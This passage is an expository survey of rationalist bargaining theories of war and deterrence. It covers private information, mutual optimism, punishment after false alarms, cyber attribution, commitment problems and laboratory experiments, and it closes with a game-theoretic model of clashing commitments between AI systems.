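Private information about strength is a greater obstacle, because each side's strength also affects what the other can expect from war. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and evenly matched sides each win half the time. A strong side that does not know its opponent's type puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If war would cost it *c*, it will give up the option of fighting only for a share of at least 0.65 − *c* on average.

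A procedure that always keeps the peace must give a weak side as much as a strong one, because no battle would ever expose a false claim to strength. Both sides must therefore expect at least 0.65 − *c*, whatever their types. Their shares can't total more than 1, so peace can be guaranteed only if 2(0.65 − *c*) ≤ 1, which means that war must cost each side at least 0.15. At that cost, an equal split satisfies everyone. If war costs each side only 0.1, each needs 0.55, or 1.1 in total, and no procedure can guarantee peace. Yet if the two sides knew each other's types, they could always find a settlement that both preferred to war.

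The two costs need not be equal. Fey and Ramsay's general condition is that they must add up to at least the difference between two probabilities. The first is A's chance of winning when A is its strongest type and B's strength is unknown. The second is A's chance of winning when A's strength is unknown and B is its strongest type. Here these are 0.65 and 0.35, so the costs must total at least 0.30.

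Fey and Ramsay used the revelation principle to cover every bargaining procedure at once. According to this principle, any equilibrium outcome of a bargaining game, however complicated, can also arise from a game in which each side simply reports its type and has no reason to lie. They showed that when the costs of fighting are too low, no such reporting game always ends in peace. So no exchange of offers, threats or mediation can guarantee peace either, as long as each side remains free to reject a settlement and fight.

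War can happen even when its costs are high enough for some bargaining procedure to guarantee peace, because the sides may use a different one. Suppose only B knows A's chance of winning, and A thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Some procedure guarantees peace if the two sides' costs of war add up to at least 0.2. But if A can make one final demand, it will run some risk of war unless the costs add up to at least 0.4. If the total is between 0.2 and 0.4, A risks war because it prefers using its bargaining power to following a peaceful procedure.

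An outsider can also help by adding to what the sides have to divide. In the example where war costs each side 0.1, a subsidy of 0.1 would be enough to satisfy both. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a powerful country or an international organisation might provide one, but if the costs of war are low, the subsidy could have to be nearly as large as the prize.

The condition also assumes that the two sides agree about how likely each type is and how strength affects the odds of victory. The Effective Altruism Foundation says that if they disagree, they may have to bargain over these estimates before bargaining over anything else. It suggests that they might let a trusted third party make the estimates from public data. It also says that each side's costs of fighting are likely to be private, and that the two sides may find it especially hard to agree on how likely different costs are.

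### Can rational agents fight because both are optimistic?

In 1904, Russia's and Japan's estimates of their own chances of victory added up to more than one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with this kind of disagreement about relative strength, which can eliminate the bargaining range. Theorists disagree about whether this explanation, called mutual optimism, can apply to rational agents.

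*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) argues that two rational sides cannot end up at war just because each expects to do well. It begins with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and both pay a small fee. If either declines, both get 0. Alice might want to play with a 4, since it beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. But Bob will not agree to play with a 3 or less, so if he does agree, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should he. Once both have ruled out 4s, a 5 can at best tie, so they should decline with a 5 too. That leaves only 6s, which would tie and leave both players paying the fee, so neither ever agrees to play.

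Fey and Ramsay argue that states learn from each other's willingness to fight, just as players learn from each other's willingness to play. A state that sees its opponent ready to fight should conclude that the opponent is probably stronger than it had thought. They prove that if both states start from the same prior beliefs, both know when war is about to happen, and either can choose a settlement instead, then no equilibrium includes war. The result holds even if the states ignore some unwelcome information, but it can fail if their prior beliefs differ in ways that evidence can't explain.

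The proof also requires that the terms of the settlement do not depend on which side chose it. Otherwise both sides might stand firm to get better terms and end up fighting even with no uncertainty. Fey and Ramsay chose these conditions to isolate optimism from other causes of war, and they do not claim that all crises meet them. If one side could start a war alone, its own optimism would be enough, and the explanation would no longer be about mutual optimism.

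Slantchev and Tarar object that these assumptions allow one side to impose peace on another that would rather fight. Suppose both sides know that war is worth 0.25 to each, and that the available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side prefers war, but in Fey and Ramsay's model the first can choose the settlement and the second must accept it. Peace here does not depend on what either side has learned. Slantchev and Tarar argue that in a real crisis the first side would have to offer at least 0.25 to prevent an attack.

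One explanation is that optimism leads to war through the risk-return trade-off. In a model with two types of opponent, weak and strong, the state making the offer is optimistic if it thinks its opponent is probably weak, and the opponent is optimistic if it knows that it is strong. An optimistic state makes the low offer, and an optimistic opponent rejects it. If either is pessimistic, they settle, so war happens in this model exactly when both are optimistic.

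Fey and Ramsay had already raised an objection to this account. When the strong opponent rejects the low offer, the other state learns that its opponent is strong and would like to offer more. By the time war begins, only one side is still optimistic, and the two states fight because the rules of the game do not allow another offer.

Slantchev and Tarar give two replies. The first is that one refusal may not reveal enough about the opponent for the state to make an offer that ensures peace. Suppose the opponent is weak, middling or strong, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and would win a war with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 respectively. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The state's best offer is 0.15, which only the weak type accepts. After a refusal, there is a 60% chance that the opponent is the middling type. If the state unexpectedly got another chance, it would offer 0.4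 and again risk war with the strong type, although 0.65 would ensure peace.

Their second reply is that a hotline that always worked would remove any reason to make concessions. If the contented state could stop every war just by making another offer, it would never have to offer anything its opponent wanted, even if the opponent would much rather fight than accept the present division. Refusals matter in bargaining because they can lead to war, and if they could not, they would reveal nothing about the opponent's strength.

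In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) considered models in which either side can start a war. They found that in many of these, including the standard bargaining model, either war or mutual optimism can occur without the other. This is compatible with Slantchev and Tarar's example, in which the two coincide, but means we cannot generalise from that example.

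Who is right therefore depends mainly on whether a side that no longer wants to fight can stop the fight without satisfying its opponent. Either dice player can do so by declining the bet, but the target of a binding threat cannot, because the threatener can inflict the harm without the target's agreement. So Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not show that rational agents would avoid carrying out such threats.

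But they are right that harm does not require optimism on both sides. In the first illustration, a target that would lose 0.2 from the harm refuses a demand for 0.4, knowing exactly what will happen to it. Only the threatener was guessing. The threatener learns from the refusal that it asked for too much, but by then it has already bound itself to inflict the harm.

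## How much harm a fully credible deterrent still inflicts

A deterrer that threatens everyone with the same punishment may have to harm some targets that would rather suffer it than comply, as may a threatener that makes everyone the same demand. If the deterrer's evidence is unreliable, it will also harm targets that did nothing wrong. A more severe punishment makes violations rarer but does more harm each time it is carried out, so the total harm could rise or fall.

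### Severity and expected harm

As an illustration, suppose a deterrer forbids some act and inflicts a loss of *H* on any target that commits it. Its evidence is perfect, and it always follows through. Each target knows what it would gain from the act and commits it if the gain exceeds *H*. The expected harm per target is the probability that the deterrer carries out the threat multiplied by the harm this does:

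*H* × P(gain > *H*).

How expected harm changes with the severity *H* depends on how common large gains are. Suppose gains follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the share of targets with a gain above *H* is e<sup>−*H*</sup>. At a severity of 1, 37% of targets commit the act, and expected harm is 0.37. At a severity of 5, fewer than 1% do, so expected harm is only 0.03 even though each of them loses five times as much.

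Very large gains may be more common than this. Suppose the chance of a gain above *H* is 1/*H*, for any *H* of at least 1. Doubling the severity then halves the number of violators and doubles the harm to each, so expected harm is 1 at every severity.

Some targets may also be impossible to deter because they haven't heard of the threat, commit the act by accident, or have nothing left to lose. If 1% of targets can't be deterred and the rest have exponential gains, expected harm falls at first, reaches a minimum of about 0.07 when the severity is a little above 6, and then rises. Beyond that point, almost all the remaining violators are undeterrable, so a harsher punishment hurts them more and prevents very few violations.

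| Severity (*H*) | Expected harm with exponential gains | Expected harm if the chance of a gain above *H* is 1/*H* | Expected harm with exponential gains and 1% of targets undeterrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

In general, a 1% increase in severity reduces expected harm only if it reduces the number of violators by more than 1%. Likewise, a shop that raises its prices by 1% loses revenue only if it loses more than 1% of its customers.

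How often targets test a severe threat, and so how much harm it does, therefore depends on the few targets with the most to gain, and the deterrer may know very little about them. At a severity of 5, about 0.7% of targets violate if gains are exponentially distributed, and about 1.7% do if one target in a hundred is also undeterrable. A deterrer that had dealt with a hundred targets could hardly tell the two cases apart. But raising the severity to 50 would do almost no harm in the first case and an average of 0.5 per target in the second.

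### Punishment after false alarms

Now suppose the punishment is severe enough to deter every target, but the evidence is unreliable. In each period a target can gain *g* by violating. If it violates, an alarm goes off with probability *d*. If it complies, a false alarm goes off with a smaller probability, *f*. The deterrer inflicts *H* after every alarm.

A target that complies can expect to lose *fH*. A target that violates gains *g* and can expect to lose *dH*. Complying is at least as good as violating if

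(*d* − *f*)*H* ≥ *g*,

so the punishment must be at least *g*/(*d* − *f*). When everyone complies, every alarm is false, and the expected harm per period is *f* times the punishment. With the smallest punishment that deters, this is *fg*/(*d* − *f*), which simplifies to

*g*/(*r* − 1),

where *r* = *d*/*f* is how many times likelier the alarm is after a violation. Economists associate this result with Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, who studied partners with imperfect evidence of what each other had done.

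For example, let *g* be 10, and suppose the alarm goes off half the time after a violation and 2% of the time otherwise. The punishment must then be about 21, and the deterrer inflicts it in one period out of fifty even though nobody cheats. The alarm is 25 times as likely after a violation as otherwise, so the expected harm is 10/24, or about 0.42 per period.

The quality of the evidence affects this harm only through *r*. Halving the false alarm rate to 1% would raise *r* to 50 and reduce expected harm to 0.20. Detecting every violation while keeping the false alarm rate at 2% would have the same effect. But if an alarm were only twice as likely after a violation as without one, expected harm would be 10 per period, as much as a target could gain by violating.

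In this equilibrium the deterrer knows that every alarm is false and punishes anyway. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, describes the same difficulty for an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works and ties pay to results. If the contract gives the employee good reason to work, the employer knows that bad results are bad luck. Once the work is done, both would gain by replacing the contract with a steadier wage. But an employee who expected this would have less reason to work, so the employer must commit not to renegotiate.

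The deterrer can reduce the harm by waiting. Pearce and colleagues compared making partners more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and giving them information sooner. These changes have the same effect when partners can observe each other perfectly, but when the evidence is unreliable, getting information sooner can make cooperation harder. Suppose the deterrer in the example waits for two periods and punishes only if the alarm went off in both. A target that complies throughout then has a 0.02 × 0.02 chance of being punished, or one in 2,500. The punishment has to be about 1,040 to deter a single violation, so the expected harm is still 0.42, but over two periods instead of one.

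This arrangement works only if the target does not learn until the end whether there was an alarm in the first period. If it knew that the first period had passed without an alarm, it could violate in the second without risk. The arrangement also requires a punishment fifty times as severe as before.

### Price wars without cheating

A price war is the classic example of punishment without a violation. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models a cartel whose members agree to produce less in order to keep prices high. Each firm can earn more in the short run by secretly exceeding its quota. The other firms cannot see its output, only the market price, which falls both when firms produce more and when demand is weak.

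The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all abandon their quotas for a fixed time, and each produces whatever is most profitable for itself given what the others produce. Prices and profits are low until the quotas return. A firm that exceeded its quota would make such an episode more likely. The cartel holds together if each firm would expect to lose at least as much profit this way as it could gain by cheating.

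In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this, because each can work out that the others have no reason to cheat. They still fight each price war, because a firm that kept to its quota while the others abandoned theirs would only lose money. They therefore need no outside means of commitment, unlike Stole's employer. If they all agreed to overlook a low price, cheating would become profitable.

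In earlier cartel models without uncertainty, the threat of a price war worked so well that none ever took place, a perfection Green and Porter called "an artifact of the certainty world." In their own model, recurrent price wars keep the cartel going. Economists had tended to interpret such wars as a sign that a cartel was breaking down, and some had concluded that governments had little need to intervene in these industries.

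Green and Porter gave an example of an industry that publishes its prices weekly. Each week of normal business carries a 2.5% chance of a price low enough to start a price war, which then lasts ten weeks. On average there are forty normal weeks between price wars, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing each other even though none of them has cheated. These figures are close to the ones Porter estimated for the cartel of American railroads in the 1880s. Green and Porter took this as presumptive evidence that the railroads had behaved as in their model. They acknowledged that their assumptions were restrictive and would fit few industries.

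The punishment in this model falls on every firm, including those that carry it out, because the firms sell the same product at the same price and cannot single anyone out. This gives them a reason to reduce the temptation to cheat. In related work, Porter found that a cartel can do better by restricting output less than a monopoly would, giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter. The formula *g*/(*r* − 1) has the same implication, since halving the gain from a violation halves the expected harm.

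### Very severe and very rare penalties

The deterrer that waited two periods reduced expected harm by punishing much less often but much more severely. The economist James Mirrlees showed in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (1999) that under some conditions this can remove almost all the harm. Under those conditions, a contract based only on results can come as close as one likes to the best outcome that would be possible if effort were visible.

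Stole sketches a proof for results that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the employee's level of effort. The employer pays a fixed wage unless the results fall below a very low threshold, in which case it punishes the employee drastically. The lower the threshold, the harsher the punishment must be, but a hard-working employee becomes so unlikely to suffer it that the expected loss shrinks towards zero.

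The same thing happens with a deterrer. Suppose its readings of each target's conduct are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 if the target complies or −1 if it violates. Violating is again worth 10, and the deterrer punishes the target whenever the reading falls below a threshold.

| Threshold | Chance of punishing a target that complies | How many times likelier after a violation | Punishment needed | Expected harm |
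|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 in 44 | 7 | 74 | 1.67 |
| −3 | 1 in 740 | 17 | 467 | 0.63 |
| −4 | 1 in 32,000 | 43 | 7,600 | 0.24 |
| −5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 110 | 319,000 | 0.09 |

The result holds only if punishment has no upper limit and the evidence of a violation strengthens without limit as readings become more extreme. If punishment were capped at 500, the deterrer could not reduce expected harm much below 0.6. If no reading were more than 25 times as likely after a violation as after compliance, expected harm could never fall below 0.42, however severe the punishment.

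Real evidence is unlikely to meet the second condition for long, because instruments fail and people make clerical errors. Suppose a fault produces a reading below −5 one time in a million, regardless of what the target did. With the threshold at −5, this would raise expected harm from 0.09 to about 0.41. A fault that rare would be very hard to discover beforehand, and it matters only because the punishment is so severe.

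### When the deterrer does not know who did it

A deterrer with several possible opponents may also punish the wrong one. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, analysed this problem with cyberattacks in mind. Their defender can make three errors:

- A false alarm, in which it perceives an attack that did not take place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate one.
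- A detection failure, in which it misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- A misidentification, in which it blames the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from. Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

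In the model, the defender gains something by retaliating against the culprit but loses by retaliating against anyone else, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough who the culprit is. Because it has not committed itself in advance, it cannot deter every attack if false alarms are possible. If nobody ever attacked, the defender would know that every alarm was false and would ignore them all, which would make attacking safe.

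Each attacker compares what it would gain from an attack with how much the attack would increase its risk of retaliation. It considers the increase rather than the total risk because the defender may retaliate against it even if it does nothing. An attacker that is already likely to be punished for others' attacks therefore has less to lose by making its own.

The attackers also affect each other, even if they have no dealings with one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more, and the others less, whenever it detects an attack. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues see this in the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence carried it out through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a natural suspect because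 it had previously hacked Sony Pictures. Such cases fit the theory but don't test it, since Russia might have attacked just as often without another plausible suspect.

Better evidence doesn't always strengthen deterrence. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to have an opportunity to attack. Israel attacks in four out of five of its opportunities, and Saudi Arabia attacks in half of its own. Iran detects two-thirds of each country's attacks, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi attacks it detects. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76% sure that Israel is responsible, so it retaliates against Israel. About one in four of these retaliations punishes Israel for a Saudi attack. When an attack looks Saudi,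 Iran is certain that Saudi Arabia is responsible and retaliates against it.

Now suppose that Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but mistakes them for Saudi ones. If the two countries attacked as often as before, an attack that looked Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran would stop retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia could then attack at every opportunity. This would reduce the chance that an Israeli-looking attack was really Israeli to about 62%, so Iran would stop retaliating for those as well. In the new equilibrium, Iran's deterrent has collapsed. Both countries always attack, and the harm Iran inflicts falls to zero because it never retaliates.

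More certainty can also make attacks more likely when there is only one possible attacker. Suppose the United States sometimes retaliates for attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, knowing that some of these are false alarms. It then learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, and it finds this code in a quarter of real attacks. Finding the code proves that North Korea attacked, but an alarm without it becomes less convincing. The United States retaliates less often after those alarms, and in the paper's numerical example the chance of an attack rises from one in four to one in three. The improvement still reduces harm to the innocent, since the chance in the same example that the United States retaliates for an attack that never happened falls from 12.5% to about 5.6%.

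Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) describes how hackers stole data from American military networks in the early 2000s, including the Air Force's flight-planning software. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians or another country posing as China, and the United States did not retaliate.

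Reducing false alarms always helps the defender, and so does detecting more attacks if it can always tell who made them. Baliga and colleagues also found that missing an attack can be better for the defender than detecting it and failing to suspect the real attacker. The defender would not retaliate against the culprit in either case, but a misleading alarm makes it less sure about everyone else's guilt.

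A defender that can commit in advance does better still. Baliga and colleagues proved that no attacker then attacks more often than before, and that the defender retaliates more often after at least some kinds of evidence. But it should not become tougher after every kind of evidence. In another of their examples, an uncommitted defender retaliates half the time both after strong evidence of an attack and after ambiguous evidence, which is equally likely whether or not there was an attack, and its opponent attacks in half of all periods. The defender does best by committing to retaliate three times in four after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence.

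Attacks then fall to a quarter of all periods. Because they are rarer, ambiguous evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, so the defender should ignore it. As Baliga told Kellogg Insight, "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off." The defender retaliates in fewer than one period in five, instead of one in three. Half of this retaliation is still for attacks that never happened, so even the best policy in this example regularly harms the innocent.

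The defender should direct its extra retaliation at the attackers it can most easily deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. Their actions are easy to trace, or they would respond most to a slightly higher risk. Baliga and colleagues criticise the US Department of Defense's 2018 cyber strategy for focusing on Russia and China, partly because this gives other attackers more freedom. Threatening an opponent that will attack whatever happens adds harm and prevents little, as does making retaliation more severe for undeterrable targets.

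### Why threateners do not always choose the largest threat

A threatener whose threats always worked could make them as large as it liked, because it would never have to carry them out. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists as an open question what determines whether threateners choose big or small threats. Economists have studied a similar choice in law enforcement, where a government decides how severely to punish each offence. *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) surveys this work, including the cost of imposing fines, the effect of mistakes, and marginal deterrence, which means discouraging offenders from committing a worse offence instead of a lesser one. Each of these can give a threatener a reason to make a smaller threat.

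Because some threats fail, the harm that undeterrable targets suffer depends heavily on whether the deterrer also loses something by punishing them. In the illustration where 1% of targets are undeterrable, a deterrer that loses 1 from each violation, and a tenth of the harm it inflicts whenever it punishes, does best with a severity of about 7.4. With a severity of 50, it would lose more than three times as much on average, mostly by punishing targets that it had no hope of deterring. But if it lost nothing by punishing, it would choose the largest threat it could make, because even a tiny reduction in violations would be worthwhile.

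Mistakes make excessive severity wasteful even if every target can be deterred. In the false alarm example, a punishment of 21 was enough. A punishment of 100 would deter no additional targets, but it would raise the expected harm to those that comply from 0.42 to 2 per period. Even a deterrer that cared nothing about compliant targets might lose from this if they could avoid dealing with the deterrer or demand compensation for the risk.

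A deterrer that has not committed itself may also hesitate to use a very destructive punishment on weak evidence. In Baliga and colleagues' model, suppose that retaliating is worth 0.25 to the defender, minus 1 if the target is innocent. The defender will then retaliate if it is more than 75% sure that the target is guilty. If a more destructive weapon is worth 0.5, minus 5 if the target is innocent, using it is better than doing nothing only if the defender is more than 90% sure.

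Adding a more destructive weapon nevertheless always strengthens deterrence in their model, because the defender can keep using the old one when the evidence is weaker. Adding a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender may be tempted to use it instead of the harsher one. A defender may therefore gain by promising never to use its milder options, which is a reason to make larger threats. The model leaves out some objections to such threats, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

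Marginal deterrence matters when a target can choose between violations. Suppose the largest punishment available is 10, and a target would gain 12 from a minor violation and 15 from a serious one. If both carry the largest punishment, the target nets 2 from the minor violation and 5 from the serious one, so it commits the serious one. If the deterrer reduces the punishment for the minor violation to 4, the target nets 8 from it and chooses it instead. The deterrer avoids the worse act and inflicts 4 instead of 10, but it no longer deters minor violations by targets that would gain between 4 and 10 from them.

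## Commitments that cannot be made and commitments that clash

In the cases so far, harm came about because one side did not know something, such as how much a target would bear or whether it had obeyed. Two agents that know everything relevant about each other can still end up fighting if one of them cannot bind itself to keep a settlement. Better means of commitment would remove that problem but worsen another, because both agents may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

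### Shifts in power

Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. One of them is in decline. It would win a war this year with probability 0.9, but next year with probability only 0.3. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and the winner takes everything from then on. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to the declining state.

The rising state would like to prevent war by making concessions, but this year it can concede at most the whole prize of 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the declining state, so if the rising state makes the final demand then, it will leave its rival only 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks even though neither side has private information.

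War leaves the rising state with 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It would rather give up this year's prize and three-quarters of next year's, which would leave it with 0.25 and give the declining state 1.75. But next year the rising state could get 0.8 by breaking that promise, and even a war would then be worth 0.6 to it. The declining state may have threatened to attack unless the rising state agreed to share its future gains, and the rising state may have wanted to comply, but it had no way to make its agreement believable.

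Who makes the final demand matters little here. If the declining state made it, it could ask for everything except the 0.6 that the rising state could get by fighting. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to the declining state, still less than the 1.7 it would get by attacking. The size of the shift matters more. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.8, peace would be worth 1.7 to it even if the rising state made the final demand, and it would have no reason to attack.

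Powell gives a general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Each side can secure a certain amount by fighting, and the rest of the total is the surplus from peace. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising side can secure grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next. In the example, that amount grows by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6, while the surplus is only 2 − 1.7 − 0.1 = 0.2. A shift must be both large and fast to meet this condition, so the same shift spread over many years need not lead to war.

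An advantage in striking first can have the same effect. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the stakes and whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the stakes to either side, and no division gives both of them that much. An equal split would give each side 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 each could expect from a war that either was equally likely to start. But a side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to attack first, which Powell treats as another sudden shift in power.

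He used commitment problems to explain wars that private information explains badly. If a lack of information were the only obstacle to peace, a satisfied state would always concede whatever its opponent wanted once it knew exactly what that was, because conceding would avoid the losses of war. Yet Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of Hitler's aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." A lack of information also makes a poor explanation for long civil wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and Fearon observed that after a few years the two sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve quite well.

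Commitment problems inside a state can also cause a war. Suppose a government has a 70% chance of winning a war over territory, and that the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. The government has a 40% chance of staying in power if it settles and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. Whoever is in power keeps nine-tenths of what the state holds and gives the rival faction the rest. Even if the other state conceded the whole territory, the government could expect only 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42 of its value. By fighting, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 0.46. The rival faction would gain by promising the government a larger share after a peaceful change of power, but it could not commit to keeping that promise.

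A deterrer may even attack an opponent it is successfully deterring because, as Powell points out, a state may prefer to try once to eliminate an opponent rather than pay to deter it forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that paying indefinitely for forces large enough to deter the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, even though he apparently believed that deterrence would work.

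### Assuring a target that complies

A threatener also has a commitment problem, because a target has little reason to comply unless it expects compliance to spare it. In the threat game, the target loses 4 if it complies and 10 if it is harmed. Suppose the threatener is certain to inflict the harm after a refusal, and the target thinks the threatener will inflict it with probability *s* even after compliance. The target then loses 4 + 10*s* on average by complying and 10 by refusing, so it complies only if *s* is below 0.6. If the threatener would follow through on a refusal only 70% of the time, the average loss from refusing falls to 7, and *s* must be below 0.3.

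In both cases, the harm has to be at least 40 percentage points more likely after refusal than after compliance for the target to comply. A threatener can therefore weaken its threat by making harm more likely, if the chance rises more after compliance than after refusal. For example, handing the decision to a vengeful commander might raise the chance of harm after refusal from 70% to 100%. If it also raised the chance after compliance from 10% to 70%, the difference would shrink from 60 points to 30, and the target would stop complying.

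The target may also expect the threatener to make further demands. Suppose the target would lose 10 if the threat were carried out, and it foresees three demands in a row, each of which would take 4 from it. If it gives in to the first, it will give in to the other two as well, because it would then lose 8 by meeting them and 10 by refusing. Giving in would therefore lose it 12 in total, so it does better to refuse at the start. The threatener could have gained 8 if it had been able to rule out a third demand.

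A threatener that foresaw the target's refusal would not commit to the threat. The lack of assurance therefore leads to harm mainly when the threatener overestimates how much the target trusts it, or when it would rather fight than leave things as they are.

The danger of further demands is greatest when the thing demanded is a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six Day War of 1967. Fearon showed in a later model that a state may make a series of concessions rather than fight at once, even though each one weakens it for the next round. If each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the stronger side can keep making demands that its opponent is just willing to accept.

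The pattern can break at a mountain pass or a river, where losing a little territory greatly reduces the chance of winning. In Fearon's model, any sudden drop in that chance could start a war between sufficiently patient states. Powell found that this happens because the losses from war in that model are tiny compared with a long future of benefits. If war instead destroys a fifth of all those benefits, the chance of winning has to drop by at least 25 percentage points for war to start, and few passes or rivers make that much difference.

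### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon treated indivisible stakes as a separate but minor possible cause of war, while Powell argued that they are not a separate cause. Suppose states A and B both claim a holy site that only one can hold, and each values it at 1. A would win a war for the site with probability 0.7, and the war would destroy a fifth of the site's value. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to B. If they drew lots, with a 70% chance for A, their expected payoffs would be 0.7 and 0.3. Both prefer the lottery to war, so a bargain exists even though the site is indivisible.

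If A loses the draw, it has nothing, but it could still start a war worth 0.56. B knows this, so it has little reason to trust the lottery. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration between two firms, which saves them the expense of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court anyway.

The same reasoning applies to agents that enjoy taking risks, another possible exception to Fearon's argument that a bargaining range always exists. A lottery with the same odds as the war offers them the same gamble without the destruction. Powell concluded that war has two broad rationalist explanations, private information and commitment problems, rather than three.

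### Shifting power in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely separate these two explanations in historical wars, so Quek (2015) tested them with a bargaining game in *Rationalist Experiments on War*. Two players, each acting as the leader of a country, bargained over 10 points. Player A demanded a share, and player B either agreed or went to war. War at this stage gave each player 5 points minus a cost of 2. If B agreed, the game moved to a second stage in which A was stronger, and war would give A 7 points and B 3, again minus 2 each. In some rounds a computer held A to its original demand, while in others A could change it.

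If A can change its demand, B should fight immediately, because fighting earns B 3 points and A could otherwise push it down to 1 later. If the computer prevents A from changing its demand, A should demand 7, and B should accept the remaining 3.

Seventy Harvard students played five rounds with enforcement and five without it, half of them starting with each rule, and met a new opponent every round. They earned 50 cents for each point in nine rounds chosen at random by computer from the whole session. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), the doctoral thesis in which the experiment first appeared, reports that 59% of games ended in war without enforcement and 20% with it. The share of wars rose from 22% to 67% among players who lost enforcement after the fifth round, and fell from 63% to 25% among those who gained it.

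The timing of the wars also fits the theory. Without enforcement, 89% of them broke out in the first stage, before power shifted. In the 82 games where B trusted A and went on to the second stage, A raised its demand 93% of the time. Only about eleven of these games then ended in war, since by then B could earn just 1 point by fighting. The players were still more peaceful without enforcement than the theory predicts, because in theory B should never have trusted A. With enforcement they were less peaceful than predicted, since 17% of games ended in war even when both players knew all the payoffs.

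Private information made almost no difference to how often war broke out. War occurred in 40% of games when players knew their opponent's cost of war, and in 39% when they knew only that it was a whole number from 0 to 4. This is weak evidence against the private-information explanation, because the range of possible costs was narrow and B had reason to fight whatever the costs were whenever A could change its demand.

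A game for a few dollars may be a poor guide to decisions about war, but Quek also found the same reasoning in Japanese records from 1941. The American oil embargo was about to weaken Japan sharply, and Japan's leaders soon came to actively favour war with the United States. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a later experiment, found fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself. Talking and meeting repeatedly also made war less likely. High costs of fighting almost eliminated war if the rising side's first offer was generous enough.

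### When both sides commit

In Quek's experiment, the computer bound only one player, and the other could see the demand before responding. When two agents can each bind themselves without first seeing what the other has done, their commitments may clash. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an analysis of how highly capable AI systems might come to fight, Clifton argues that no improvement in the ability to make or prove commitments removes this danger, because an agent sometimes has to commit while unsure what others have committed to.

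One model of this is a game of Chicken over a prize worth 1. Each side either commits to harming the other unless it gets the whole prize, or stays uncommitted. If only one commits, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1/2. If both do, they carry out their threats and each loses *L*.

Let *q* be the probability that the other side commits. Committing is then worth (1 − *q*) − *qL* on average, and staying uncommitted is worth (1 − *q*)/2. These are equal when

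*q* = 1/(1 + 2*L*).

When each side commits with this probability, the two are in equilibrium and clash with probability *q*². The game also has two equilibria in which one side always commits and the other always yields, so nobody suffers harm. But two similar agents that have never met have no obvious way to settle which should yield.

| Loss to each side in a clash (*L*) | Chance that each side commits | Chance of a clash | Expected harm to each side |
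|---|---|---|---|
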